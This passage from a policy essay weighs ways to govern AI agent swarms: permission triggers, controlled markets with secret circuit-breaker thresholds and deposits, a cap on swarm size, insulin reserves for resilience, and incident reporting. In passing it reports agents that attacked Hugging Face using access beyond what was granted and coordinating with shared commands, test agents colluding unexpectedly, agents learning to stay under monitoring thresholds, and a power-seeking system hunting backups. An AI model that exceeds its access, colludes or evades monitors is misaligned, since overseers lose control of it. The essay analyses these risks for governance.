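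The strongest objection to this trigger is that an agent's permissions may not show what it can do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used access that nobody had meant to give them. Regulators who start with an agent's authority may therefore still need capability tests to find out which limits it could get around.

Pattison and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that companies will use access rules to shut out useful agents. They report that in a case between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, a standard is emerging that requires an agent to have permission from both the user and the website. A medical supplier could use this standard to block agents that compare its prices with a competitor's. Pattison and colleagues want agents to declare who authorised them and for what purpose. In return, websites would have to publish their policies on agents and restrict agents only to prevent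 concrete harms, by the least restrictive means available.

### Markets designed for agents

Tomašev and colleagues think general capability may emerge from a network of agents, so they want agents to trade inside a controlled market. The market would have four layers of protection: its own rules, minimum safety standards for each agent, continuous monitoring, and outside regulation. These layers work well together only if they tend to fail for different reasons.

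In such a market, the clinics' agents would read outside information through approved gateways, where a filter might catch the false recall. Each agent would have an identity tied to its legal owner. If cancellations suddenly rose, a "circuit breaker" could slow the agents or pause trading until someone investigated. Its exact thresholds would stay secret, because agents might otherwise learn to stay just below them.

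Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that agents put down a deposit before they accept high-stakes work. Their owner would lose it if an independent AI overseer found malice or negligence. A deposit deters cheating when its size times the chance of being caught exceeds the gain. With a $1,000 deposit and a 20% chance of being caught, cheating pays only if it brings in more than $200. But deposits for 5,000 agents would tie up $5 million, which a firm with 12 employees may not have. The rule could therefore leave the market to large companies, and Tomašev and colleagues worry about agents' power becoming concentrated.

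They acknowledge several other difficulties. Many of the tools do not exist yet. Safer agents may cost more to run and lose business to riskier ones. A market sealed off from the outside world would be safe but useless, and any connection that makes it useful could also let harm spread beyond it. Whoever controls the market's central systems could also abuse them.

In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) thinks several separate markets are more likely than one. A few platforms would govern their own agents tightly, but nobody could settle disputes between platforms. If the clinics' agents ran on one platform and the suppliers' agents on another, a clinic without insulin might find no one with the authority to restore its order.

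### A ban on large swarms

Davenport makes a simpler proposal, to outlaw large swarms of agents. He doesn't oppose agents in general and has co-written a book about them. Some researchers hope agents will monitor one another, but Davenport wants people to monitor them, which he estimates limits a group to about ten agents.

His ban would clearly apply to the clinics' 5,000 agents. It would also apply to almost every large company, if the forecasts are roughly right. TechRadar's *Forget the AI apocalypse, businesses face a real risk in agent sprawl*, by a software company executive, cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that the average Fortune 500 company could have more than 150,000 agents by 2028. At ten agents per person, that company would need 15,000 supervisors. Some large groups of agents are also harmless or useful, such as the hospital agents CBS News describes, which retrieve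 patient records and coordinate admissions.

A law that banned only groups of agents that work together would have applied to OpenAI's July test too late to prevent anything. OpenAI did not intend its agents to cooperate when it started the test, so they would have become an illegal swarm only after they found one another.

The word "swarm" may not describe the Hugging Face attackers. The psychologist Michael Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, argues that members of a swarm only respond to their neighbours, as birds in a flock do. He calls the attackers a tribe because they invented shared commands and created identity badges to keep out impostors. A court that accepted his distinction might find that a ban on swarms didn't cover the attack that inspired it.

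A headcount avoids that argument but is easy to evade. The small firm could split into 556 companies with no more than nine agents each, all using the same model and reading the same website, and the false recall would do as much damage. A ban also works poorly against people who already break the law. Marcus and colleagues say that bans won't solve the problem of swarms that spread misinformation, and want social media platforms to monitor continuously for statistically unlikely coordination between accounts.

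A limit on the number of agents would be easier to justify for dangerous tests than for ordinary business. A developer that runs hacking exercises could start with ten agents and add more only after reviewing what they did. This rule would have slowed OpenAI's test in July but would not affect a hospital's admissions.

### Preparing for failures nobody predicts

Murray concluded that society should work on resilience, the ability to keep going through a failure and recover from it. This work doesn't have to wait for a trigger, so it doesn't depend on how anyone defines AGI, agent or swarm.

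The clinics could keep two extra weeks of insulin in the fridge. If each clinic uses $1,000 worth a week, the reserve would cost $2,000 to buy, plus $160 a year in lost returns if the clinic could otherwise have earned 8% on that money. For all 5,000 clinics, that is $10 million at the start and $800,000 a year, provided they use the oldest insulin first so that little of it expires. The reserve would give people two weeks to discover the false recall and reorder, and it would help just as much after a flood or a strike at the factory.

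This kind of protection tends to disappear when nothing goes wrong. Clinics buy ordering agents partly to cut costs, and an agent told to do that has a good reason to run down a reserve nobody has touched for a year. Regulators or insurers might have to require the reserve and check that it still exists.

People who focus on irreversible catastrophe have a stronger objection. The power-seeking system Carlsmith describes would work against recovery, and it might look for the backups first. Resilience is more useful against a virus that a terrorist designed with AI, because hospital capacity and fast vaccine production would save lives wherever the virus came from. But a bad enough pandemic could still overwhelm both.

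### What every camp could accept

Mandatory incident reporting is probably the easiest measure to agree on. Tsipursky wants companies to report serious incidents by a fixed deadline, with enough technical evidence for independent investigators to work out what happened. Murray's supporters would learn how agents fail, while those who worry about general capability would see more of the warning shots Carlsmith describes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to learn from early failures, which it can't do if companies keep them secret.

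The reports should also state the exact model and how many agents were running, so that researchers can work out failure rates, which they can't do from existing lists of incidents. If the clinics' 5,000 agents were the only ones using their model for this work, the false recall fooled all of them, but if another five million saw the same notice and ignored it, the problem probably lay in how this firm set up its agents.

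The camps could also agree that an agent with significant powers should have an identifiable owner who can switch it off. Patchwork theorists need to know which agents belong to whom before they can detect a network of agents that is becoming generally intelligent. Pattison and colleagues want agents to identify themselves so that websites stop treating them all as malicious. Narayanan and Kapoor also support resilience, Murray's preferred policy, though they don't share his fear of agents.

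People who agree on these measures would still disagree about whether companies should keep building more capable models. Sanders and Casar would pause the most advanced development until a new federal agency had written its rules. Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". Many people who fear general capability would accept incident reports and insulin reserves but still want the pause, because they don't expect those measures to stop a system that can defeat attempts to correct it.
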